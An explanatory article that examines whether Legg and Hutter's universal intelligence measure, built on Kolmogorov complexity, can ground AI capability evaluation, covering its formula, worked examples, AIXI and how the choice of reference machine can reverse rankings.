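# Can intelligence measures built on environment complexity ground capability evaluation?

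## Measuring a machine's ability without a human yardstick

Capability evaluation is the measurement of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers, researchers and governments use it to compare systems, track progress and decide when a system is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Most tests use tasks that people picked, and scores are usually compared with human performance on the same tasks. A smaller line of work, rooted in theoretical computer science, tries to avoid both kinds of reliance on people. Its measures rate a system by its performance across a vast set of computer-generated environments, giving more weight to those that a short program can describe. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes the best-known of these measures, which adds up a system's performance over every environment that a computer can simulate.

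The human yardstick is the default because people have a rough idea of what other people can do. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) finds it in benchmarks as different as the language tests GLUE and MMLU and the games of Go and StarCraft. A careful version from Google DeepMind is *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Shane Legg (2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory and reasoning, and proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's result on each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* uses a single reference point, the well-educated adult, and adapts tests that psychologists wrote for people.

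Results like these depend on who took the test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, criticize AI researchers for often using whichever people are easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and argue that claims of "human-level" performance shift with the sample and the benchmark. They cite GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts average about 70% and the leading models of the time scored 85 to 88%. This gap does not measure how much more able the models are, because points on one set of questions do not convert into points on any other.

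A percentile also can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample, even if one is far more capable than the other. Burnell and colleagues concede that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They also expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that people lack, which a list of human faculties would leave out.

Legg and Hutter made a similar complaint about IQ in 2007. An IQ is a position within a population, rescaled so that the average is 100. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology, so a machine's score would change from year to year even if the machine stayed the same. Tests of resemblance to people have other problems. In the Turing test, judges hold a typed conversation and try to tell a machine from a person. Legg and Hutter report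 in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that at least one human has failed the test because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare.

Using today's AI systems as the yardstick only postpones the problem. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, argues that a benchmark whose difficulty comes from people or current systems "becomes circular, or saturates soon". A test is saturated when the best systems solve nearly everything, so it no longer separates them. This has been a problem for METR, a nonprofit that rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its test was nearly saturated and that the human times for its longest tasks were more often guesses. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also of METR, had reported in *AI R&D-relevant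 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Without such measurements, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out, developers lose the means to notice gains and make informed deployment decisions.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter start from the informal definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then express each part mathematically. The agent is the system being measured, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it.

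One example environment is the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the agent guesses how many will land heads (0, 1 or 2). The guess is the action and the settled coins are the observation. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, which is the most any strategy can achieve.

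Now suppose the coins are loaded, and each lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up in 81% of rounds and a single head in only 18%. The agent that always guesses 1 drops to 18 cents a round. An agent that keeps count of the heads will soon switch to guessing 2 and earn close to 81 cents. On fair coins, the second agent might have looked no better than the first. We need more than one environment to see that only the second agent learns, which is why the definition includes a wide range of them.

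In the formal version, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Neither rule describes the internal workings of the agent or environment. The agent can be a learning algorithm or a person pressing buttons, and the rewards yield a number for either without comparing the two.

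Legg and Hutter use rewards because they cannot assume that an arbitrary machine understands instructions. People train animals with rewards for the same reason. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can do badly either because the task is beyond it or because it has not yet worked out what the task is, and that the total reward does not distinguish between the two. This is a handicap for a language model that could have learned the task from a one-line instruction.

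Any short list of environments would bring back the human choice of tasks, so Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can work out. This includes environments that involve chance, since a very short program can state the odds of a fair coin toss even though it can't predict the result. The resulting set is infinite, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. Some environments therefore have to count for more than others, and Legg and Hutter use program length to decide which.

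### Program length as a measure of complexity

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Choose one, call it the reference machine, and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce that object. Take two strings of 32 digits:

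01010101010101010101010101010101

01101000111010110010111100010011

If we use English in place of the programming language, "write 01 sixteen times" describes the first string in 22 characters. The second string looks like a run of coin tosses, and its obvious description is "write" followed by the whole string, which takes 38 characters. If both strings were extended to a million digits, the first description would grow by a few characters and the second by almost a million.

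Most strings resemble the second. There are about 4.3 billion strings of 32 bits but only about 4.2 million programs shorter than 22 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program that short, whatever the reference machine.

The choice of universal machine affects a string's K. But one universal machine can simulate another by using a translating program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to K. Environments have complexity in the same sense as strings. The Two Coins Game takes only a few lines of code, while a faithful simulation of a city would take many more.

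No program can compute K. The natural method would be to run every program up to about the length of the string and keep the shortest one that prints it. But some programs never stop, and no general procedure can tell which ones. This is known as the halting problem. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains this obstacle and then proves that no other method works either.

The proof is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a 10,000-bit program computed K correctly for every string. Add a 1,000-bit loop that goes through all strings in order, shortest first, and prints the first one whose K is at least a million. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits. The combined program is 11,000 bits long, but it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the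 10,000-bit program cannot exist.

K can still be approximated from above. The length of any program that produces an object is an upper bound on the object's K, and a longer search may find a shorter program. But no general method can confirm that a program is the shortest.

### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter give each environment a weight of 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. This weighting is called the universal distribution. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets less than a millionth. The weight halves with each added bit because the number of possible programs doubles. They also use a reference machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

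Their reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle that among hypotheses which fit the data one should prefer the simplest. Intelligence tests for people already rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, because the k-th number is 2k. Yet the polynomial

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. It is the rule 2k with an extra term, 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), which equals zero at the first four places and 48 at the fifth. Replace the 2 in front of that term with another number and the sequence can continue with anything at all. The data cannot settle the matter, then, and the test-setter marks 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

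An agent in an unknown environment is like the person taking that test. Many environments are consistent with what it has seen so far, and it must act on a guess about which are likely. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that favors simple explanations will do well on average, though it may still lose in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and, for each, asks "Yes or No?". Answering "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A dim player who had missed the pattern might say "No" and live. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer given the evidence, and answering that way raises an agent's average score over many environments.

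Hernández-Orallo notes that many philosophers of induction see no reason to prefer one mechanism over another when both fit the data, so for them the weights have no foundation. Accepting Occam's razor does not settle how much more weight simpler hypotheses should get, since a weight that fell by a third with each bit would also satisfy it. Legg and Hutter call halving the weight with each bit natural and point to the strong theoretical results on prediction that follow from it. Those results concern how well an ideal reasoner learns, and do not show that the tasks an evaluator cares about are the ones with short programs.

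Because K is incomputable, the weights are too. If the shortest known program for an environment is 60 bits long, but an undiscovered one is 50 bits long, the environment gets about a thousandth of its proper weight, and nobody would be able to tell that the weight is wrong.

### From a definition to a usable measure

Legg and Hutter offer a definition of intelligence and say that it is not a practical test. They defend this choice by analogy with randomness. In the standard definition, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. If passing the battery were the definition, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed, and it would count as random. They argue that it is better to define the concept as strongly as possible and then keep improving the tests.

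That is a reasonable policy for a theory, but an evaluator assessing a real system needs a test, and building one means giving up parts of the definition. The test has to use a finite sample instead of the infinite set of environments, and something computable instead of K. Legg and Hutter expect such estimates to have flaws that the definition lacks. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges definitions of intelligence by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which are similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Legg and Hutter's definition is highly exact, but its fruitfulness, which for Chen includes whether anyone can test it, is much less certain.

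A measure of this kind can ground capability evaluation only if people can rely on its scores when deciding what to do with a real system. Whether they can depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the ranking of systems survive a change in the arbitrary choices? Somebody has to pick a reference machine, and in any actual test a sample of environments as well. Legg and Hutter admit that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

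2. Can the score be estimated for a real system? An estimate needs a stand-in for K, and enough environments, each run for long enough, that the result does not hang on luck.

3. Does it predict success on tasks outside the test? IQ tests owe much of their standing to the fact that scores predict how well people do in their studies. A score from generated environments needs a comparable record with machines.

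4. Does any value of it correspond to a level of possible harm? A developer or regulator who sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, has to know where on the scale a system becomes able to do serious damage.

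## The universal intelligence score: performance summed over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter combine the agent, the environments and the weights in one formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The universal intelligence score Υ (upsilon) of an agent π is a weighted sum (Σ) of its expected total rewards across every environment μ in a set E. The expected total reward V(π, μ) is what the agent would collect in μ over an endless run, averaged over the possible random outcomes. The sum multiplies each V(π, μ) by the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity.

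The set E contains every computable environment in which no agent can earn a total reward above 1. Since the weights also sum to at most 1, the score lies between 0 and 1, as Hibbard points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008).

Legg and Hutter anticipate the objection that the real world may not be computable. They reply that no known law of physics is incomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but they cannot compute anything an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time. Even if physicists discovered an incomputable process, computable approximations would describe most situations very accurately, so an agent that did well across E would most likely still do well in the world.

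### Why total reward has a limit

Without a limit on total reward, it is unclear which of two agents has done better. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads by 936 to about 900, and over an endless run both totals are infinite.

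The usual solution is a discount rate, which shrinks rewards more the further in the future they are. At a rate of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent judged this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and any such horizon is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single measure, and each discount rate would produce a different one.

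They therefore drop the discount rate and require the total reward in each environment to be at most 1. The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it pays up to a dollar a round forever. The rule is met if the game instead pays 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head has a V of 0.5 in this version.

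This makes the weighting of early and late rewards part of each environment. Suppose the coins are loaded so that each lands heads nine times in ten, and an agent guesses one head for three rounds before switching to two. By the time it switches, seven-eighths of the possible reward is gone. Its V is about 0.26, compared with 0.18 for an agent that never switches and 0.81 for one that guesses two heads from the start. The learner does better in other versions of the game in E, where rewards shrink more slowly. But the cap does not guarantee time to learn. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) points out that the cap admits an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterward.

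The online essay *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* objects that a cap on total reward is unrealistic. Legg and Hutter had already answered a similar criticism. They argue that the universe has no rewards of its own, and that a reward is somebody's interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that gives out rewards, and the cap would apply to that system. For simplicity, they make this system part of the environment. The agent could not control it, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward.

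### A case with three environments and two agents

Suppose E contained only three environments. One rewards the agent for pressing the same button every round, another for alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. The complexities below are invented, and chess would need far more than 12 bits. The specialist plays perfect chess and presses buttons at random in the other two environments. The generalist picks up simple patterns but cannot play chess.

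| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternating buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The specialist scores 0.0625 + 0.0156 + 0.0002, or about 0.078. The generalist scores 0.1125 + 0.025, or about 0.138. In a plain average of the three rewards, the specialist would have scored higher, at 0.67 to the generalist's 0.57.

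Perfect chess adds only 0.0002 to the specialist's score. If the generalist also learned to play perfectly, a drop in its same-button reward from 0.900 to 0.898 would cancel the gain.

### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check whether the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, with a low score that is still above zero because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend the framework to include punishments, so that scores can be negative. On reference machines with a suitable symmetry, an agent that ignores rewards then scores exactly 0. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes a version of the measure in which certain agents all score 0 even though some of them,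 in a certain sense, outperform others.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also gets a very low score, for the same reason as the specialist in the table. Legg and Hutter rank a very basic learner above both Deep Blue and the random agent, but they do not say whether Deep Blue beats the random agent. The basic learner records the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it acts at random. This lets it exploit some of the structure in a great many environments.

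The basic learner fails when the right action depends on what it did last. In one of their examples, the agent can go up or down, observes nothing, and earns a reward whenever its action differs from the previous one. The basic learner's table has one entry for "up" and one for "down", and neither records the previous action. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate, so they rank it higher.

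Neither learner plans ahead, which matters in an environment like a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round for 16 times the resting reward. Because all rewards halve each round, climbing and sliding earns a little over five times as much as resting twice. An agent that picks the action with the best next reward rests, except when it climbs by chance. An agent that adds up its estimated rewards for the next two rounds climbs, and it ranks higher still.

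This order is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally. They reason that an agent with a longer memory can adapt to anything that one with a shorter memory can. But a bigger table also takes longer to fill, and under the cap slow learning can make an agent miss most of the reward. They acknowledge that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which one scores higher. They also suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialized for human senses, but only experiments could settle this.

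The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) restates the score as the reward from a single weighted mixture of environments. An environment is drawn at random, with probability equal to its weight, and the agent is placed in it without being told which one it is. The agent's universal intelligence score is its average reward over such draws. The weights may sum to less than 1, in which case the leftover probability adds no reward.

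No agent scores higher on average than AIXI, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine, a condition that Hibbard (2015) states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. At each step, AIXI considers every environment that could have produced the history so far, and weights each by its original weight times the probability of that history in that environment. It then works out everything that could follow from each possible action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter also proved that AIXI converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can do so.

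Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs the exact value of K. Even if K were known, working out all the possible futures would be infeasible. The scale therefore has a defined maximum that we can't calculate. The score also doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that nobody would call a rat with human-level problem-solving abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

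### How much of the score comes from trivial environments

A single 10-bit environment has about as much weight as a million 30-bit ones. Hibbard notes that on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. This is because the weights have a finite sum, so adding them from largest to smallest eventually leaves a remainder as small as you like.

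How soon that happens is less certain. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the roughly 16 environments of complexity 4 or below would have about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen". They assume that complexity 1 takes half the weight. If complexities 2, 3 and 4 then take a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth, the total is 93.75%. But these weights are inconsistent with 16 environments. On a machine where no program is the beginning of another, 16 programs of at most four bits must all be exactly four bits long, and together they take all the weight. Practical programming languages also have no four-bit environments.

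Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, makes the same complaint with a higher limit. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. He gives no calculation, and the true share depends on how many environments there are at each length. Each extra bit halves the weight of one environment, but it can also nearly double the number of environments. If all n-bit environments together had a share of 1/(n(n + 1)), which is a half for one bit, a sixth for two and a twelfth for three, complexities up to 4 would have 80% of the weight and complexities up to 100 would have 99%. So the weight does concentrate on short programs, but the 95% figure is only illustrative.

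Many environments with short programs are useless for comparing agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention one that is highly probable on many reference machines but always gives the same observation and reward, so it adds the same amount to every agent's score. They also doubt that an agent that solves every environment below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere. A genius who was careless with simple things would get a bad score. Hibbard adds that a few lucky early actions in simple environments can give a weaker agent a lead that a stronger one can't make up in hard environments.

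He also questions whether Occam's razor supports these weights. The principle favors short answers, but here the programs are the questions, and longer questions tend to be harder, so arguably they should count for more. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by saying that the score should reward a preference for simple guesses. That makes sense if the aim is to measure how well an agent reasons from limited evidence. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can carry out a long, intricate task has much less reason to accept the weights, because such tasks barely count under them.

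### Setting a minimum complexity

Hibbard proposes leaving out the smallest environments. He replaces general programs with finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, and admits only those with between L and H states. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The upper limit makes the set finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink toward zero, and larger environments could count for more than smaller ones.

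Hernández-Orallo and Dowe discuss the same idea as a minimum complexity. It would make the score less dependent on the reference machine, but they see no clear way to choose L. Without simple environments, the test also could not evaluate agents of low ability, because they might fail everything. Agents usually need more time in large environments before their results are reliable, so the test would take longer. They also mention a gentler option, which gives equal weight to every environment up to some complexity and lets the weights fall very slowly after that.

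Hibbard proved that weighting all environments in a finite set equally can make the measure useless. If all finite state machines of the same size have the same weight, and none of them ever returns to an earlier state, then every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For every machine that gives a high reward after a given action, another behaves identically up to that point and then gives a low one. An agent therefore can't use its experience to predict what comes next, so learning doesn't improve its score.

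His proof adapts the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Some critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, so it does not apply to their measure. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, go further and argue for a universal bias that lets an algorithm succeed in all interesting problem domains. These results make a good case for favoring environments with some regularity, but like Occam's razor, they do not settle how steeply the weights should fall with complexity.

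*Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) drops the weighted sum. It arranges environments into sets numbered by increasing difficulty, and an agent's score is the number of the hardest set it can pass. This keeps easy environments from outweighing hard ones, but someone has to define the sets.

### What counts as the agent

The learners in Legg and Hutter's examples are small, self-contained programs. Many of today's AI systems consist of a language model, a prompt and tools such as a web browser. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside its network, and ordinary use doesn't change them.

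A system with fixed parameters can still learn, in the sense that it can respond differently to different histories. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes how a language model adapts to the text it is given while its parameters stay the same. In the Two Coins Game with loaded coins, such a model could read the record of earlier tosses and switch to guessing two heads.

It is less clear whether the prompt belongs to the environment or the agent. If it belongs to the environment, it is an observation that every agent tested there receives, whereas changing a prompt that belongs to the agent creates a new agent with a new score. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) shows that a language model generating text step by step is a universal computer, even if its parameters are random and untrained. In principle, an untrained model could therefore match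 the score of any program that somebody managed to encode in its prompt, though the ability would have come from whoever wrote the prompt.

Tools raise a similar problem. The online essay *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* observes that a billion dollars would vastly increase a person's ability to achieve goals without making the person any more intelligent. The formula can handle this if the money is part of the environment, because every agent then starts with the same amount. An evaluator can treat a web browser the same way. But if the browser counts as part of the agent, adding it can raise the score with no change to the model.

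The formula doesn't specify where to draw the line between agent and environment. To find out what a deployed system can do, it makes sense to test the model, prompt and tools together. To find out whether a new model is better than the last one, an evaluator should keep the prompt and tools the same. In both cases the score applies to the combination tested, and a better prompt could later raise it.

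### Learning or stored knowledge

The universal intelligence score does not show whether a model did well in an environment by working out the solution on the spot or because it had met something similar in training. Psychologists make a comparable distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, and crystallized intelligence, which comes from accumulated knowledge.

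Alexander proves that a single environment can never measure intelligence, at least if the environment involves no chance. Whatever actions an agent takes there, a second agent can repeat them in order from a list, ignoring everything it observes, and earn exactly the same reward.

A single fixed list of actions can't score well across many environments, because different environments call for different actions, but a lookup table that gives an action for every possible history still could. A finite number of environments determines nearly all of the score, and because total reward is capped, an agent collects nearly all of its reward in each of them within a finite number of rounds. A big enough table of AIXI's choices could therefore come as close to AIXI's score as you like, although it would be far too large to build.

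The philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind, a giant table of questions and answers, to argue that intelligent behavior does not prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that his argument applies to their measure, as it does to any test of behavior, but say this does not bother them. An agent with a very high score can succeed in a huge range of environments, which is what they want to measure, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They respond similarly to John Searle's Chinese room argument, which holds that a system can appear intelligent without understanding anything. They argue that if understanding improves performance, the score already includes its effect, and if it makes no measurable difference, it is of no practical concern. They treat consciousness, creativity and emotion the same way.

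This is a consistent position for a score that covers every environment. A real test covers only some, and an evaluator wants to know how the system will do in the rest. Learning during the test gives some reason to expect that the system can learn elsewhere, but stored answers may be useless outside the environments they came from. The problem is worse when weight is concentrated on a few environments, because those have the shortest programs and are the easiest to list. A developer who knew the reference machine could train a model on them and raise its score without improving the model's performance anywhere else.

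Legg and Hutter foresaw a smaller version of this problem. They write that if a test runs through the environments from the shortest program to the longest, the evaluator must reset the agent between environments, or the agent could cheat by learning how the test generates them. Resetting a language model clears the record of the test so far, but not what the model learned in training.

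## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

No environment has a weight until somebody picks a reference machine, because K counts the bits of a program in that machine's language. The usual reason for not worrying about the choice is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and U′, there is a number c such that every environment μ satisfies

|K_U(μ) − K_U′(μ)| ≤ c

This follows from the translating programs described earlier, which let one universal machine run programs written for another. There is one translator for each direction, and c is the length of the longer one, so c depends on the two machines but not on the environment.

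The universal intelligence score weights each environment by 2^(−K), so if switching from U to U′ changes K by at most c bits, each weight changes by at most a factor of 2^c. The rewards do not depend on the machine, so an agent's score on U′ is between 1/2^c and 2^c times its score on U. If c is 1, an agent that scores 0.2 on U scores between 0.1 and 0.4 on U′. If c is 10, the limits are about 0.0002 and 205, which barely constrain the score because it can't exceed 1.

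Rankings are even less secure, because two agents' scores can move in opposite directions. If one falls by a factor of 2^c while the other rises by the same factor, the ratio between them changes by a factor of 4^c. The theorem therefore guarantees the order of two agents only if one scores more than 4^c times as much as the other, which is about a million times as much when c is 10. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* derives the same 4^c limit for the change in an environment's weight when all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, and notes that such constants may be large because they grow exponentially with the length of the translator.

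### A ranking that reverses

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.8. On one machine the shortest programs for the two environments are 2 and 5 bits long, and on another they are 5 and 2 bits long.

| | Weights | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/4 and 1/32 | 0.225 + 0.006 = 0.231 | 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125 |
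| Second machine | 1/32 and 1/4 | 0.028 + 0.050 = 0.078 | 0.013 + 0.200 = 0.213 |

A wins on the first machine and B wins on the second, although neither agent has changed. The second machine can simply be a copy of the first in which every program that used to produce one environment now produces the other. No complexity changes by more than three bits, so by the theorem, scores can change by a factor of up to 8. A's score falls to about a third of its original value and B's rises by 70%, both well within that limit.

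Legg and Hutter expected a change of reference machine to have only minor effects on the scores of highly intelligent agents, as long as both machines are simple. They also reported that the ranking of their simple learners was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. The first claim is a conjecture about agents that nobody had tested, and both claims depend on what counts as a simple or natural machine. The theorems about machines in general give much less reason to expect small effects.

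### Giving one environment most of the weight

Hibbard showed in 2009 that one can choose a reference machine that makes almost the whole score depend on any single environment. For example, one can modify any universal machine so that the one-bit program "1" simulates chess. On the new machine, a program that begins with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 never finishes, and a program that begins with eleven 0s runs its remaining bits on the original machine.

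The new machine is universal, because it can run anything the old one could if the program is eleven bits longer. But chess now has a weight of 1/2 and all other environments together have less than a thousandth, so an agent's score is almost exactly half its reward at chess. The chess specialist from the earlier three-environment example would score about 0.5 and the generalist almost nothing, which reverses their order.

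The same method works against AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine. In a longer version of the paper, Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible behavior over the first n rounds. In those rounds, the environment gives AIXI no reward and gives another agent the maximum. If early rewards make up most of the total, the other agent can outscore AIXI on a reference machine that gives this environment a high weight.

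Jan Leike and Hutter later turned this kind of construction into a general result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). A universal prior gives every environment some positive weight, with a total of at most 1. The universal distribution is one example. Their basic step is to take any universal prior that a program can approximate from below, shrink all its weights to a thousandth, and give the remaining 99.9% to any environment they choose. Every environment still has some weight, so the result is again a universal prior.

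In Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction that the universal distribution comes from, mixing is equivalent to changing the machine. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats choosing a universal machine and choosing a computable weighting as the same problem, and reports that many regard it as a main challenge for the theory.

In Leike and Hutter's simplest example, only the agent's first action in an environment matters. One action leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, an agent that always takes the action leading to heaven scores at least 0.999, and one that always takes the other scores at most 0.001. A score meant to summarize performance across all environments then depends almost entirely on one action.

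One can make AIXI fail by finding out which action it takes first, then having that action lead to hell and all others lead to heaven. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1 (their Corollary 14). This result needs no assumption about AIXI's abilities, because AIXI can't learn anything before its first action.

### Why an ideal learner can stay wrong

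Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that AIXI may never overcome a bad starting point, even though one might expect a good enough learner to do so eventually. Their construction takes any computable rule of behavior, such as never pressing a button, and defines an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of all environments while the agent follows the rule, but gives it zero reward forever once it breaks the rule.

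If this environment has half the weight and the original mixture has half of one percent, the odds are 100 to 1 that breaking the rule leads to hell. If AIXI breaks it by pressing a button, its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, even if the original mixture would have given the maximum reward. If doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.05, AIXI will do nothing.

AIXI can't learn whether the threat is real by waiting, because both possibilities produce exactly the same observations as long as it follows the rule. It could find out only by pressing a button, and it has calculated that this isn't worth the risk. AIXI breaks the rule only if its expected reward for following the rule drops to around 0.01. Leike and Hutter choose smaller numbers than these, which makes AIXI earn almost exactly what the rule would earn in any environment.

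Corollary 13 keeps the measure fixed and changes AIXI. Some computable agents score very close to the minimum, such as a large enough lookup table of a reward-minimizing agent's choices. If AIXI is made dogmatic about one of these agents, it also scores close to the minimum on the original measure. Corollary 15 changes the measure instead. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which it scores almost as high as the best possible agent.

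In Corollary 15, an agent that scores "almost as much as the best" can still have a low score. With the numbers above, the idle agent scores about 0.025 and no other agent can score more than 0.03, because the threat of hell limits the other agents' scores without raising the idle agent's. A simpler use of mixing avoids this problem. An environment can give full reward for as long as an agent behaves in a specified way and none afterward. If the specified behavior is idleness and this environment has 99% of the weight, the idle agent scores at least 0.99.

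### No ranking holds on every machine

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers who use Kolmogorov complexity have a standard response to the arbitrary choice of universal machine: they prove only theorems that hold for every choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that are part of the world they predict, is a recent example. It acknowledges that it has replaced an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine, then proves its main theorem for every machine.

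An evaluator could try the same approach and accept that one agent is better than another only if it scores higher on every reference machine. The better agent would then have to do at least as well as the other in every environment, because if it did worse in even one, someone could choose a machine that gives that environment enough weight to reverse the order.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this standard. If two agents with fixed rules behave identically for a while and then, after some history, choose different actions, there is an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to whichever agent you prefer and 0 forever to the other. Each agent therefore beats the other in some environments. For any ranking of two such agents, some universal prior reverses it, provided that they differ while rewards still count. The practice that rescues theorems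 about complexity therefore cannot be used to determine which agent is more capable.

An evaluator also cannot remove the dependence on a reference machine by weighting all environments equally. Hibbard's no-free-lunch result shows that every agent then gets the same score, provided the environments never return to an earlier state. He grants that this condition may seem artificial, but argues that the physical universe meets it. The universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information by one estimate, so it is a finite machine, and by the second law of thermodynamics it never repeats a state.

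Hibbard wondered whether a universal machine could produce the same tie. The obstacle was that Legg and Hutter's sum counts each distinct environment once, however many programs produce it. Leike and Hutter count every program instead, and with that change they build such a machine, which they call the indifference prior. Suppose the agent has two buttons and only the first m rounds matter. Each program on the new machine starts with m extra bits, one per round, which determine whether the buttons swap functions in that round. All combinations of bits have equal weight, so for every program in which the left button gives the reward, there is an equally weighted one in which the right button does. The agent's actions in those m rounds therefore don't affect its expected reward, and every agent gets the same score.

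### How contrived the bad machines are

These machines were designed to cause problems, and nobody would choose one in good faith. An obvious remedy is to admit only machines that can translate to and from some ordinary machine using short programs. The ordinary machine should need a long program to imitate a machine that gives a very short program to a strange, complicated environment. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the length of these translation programs for the machines they constructed.

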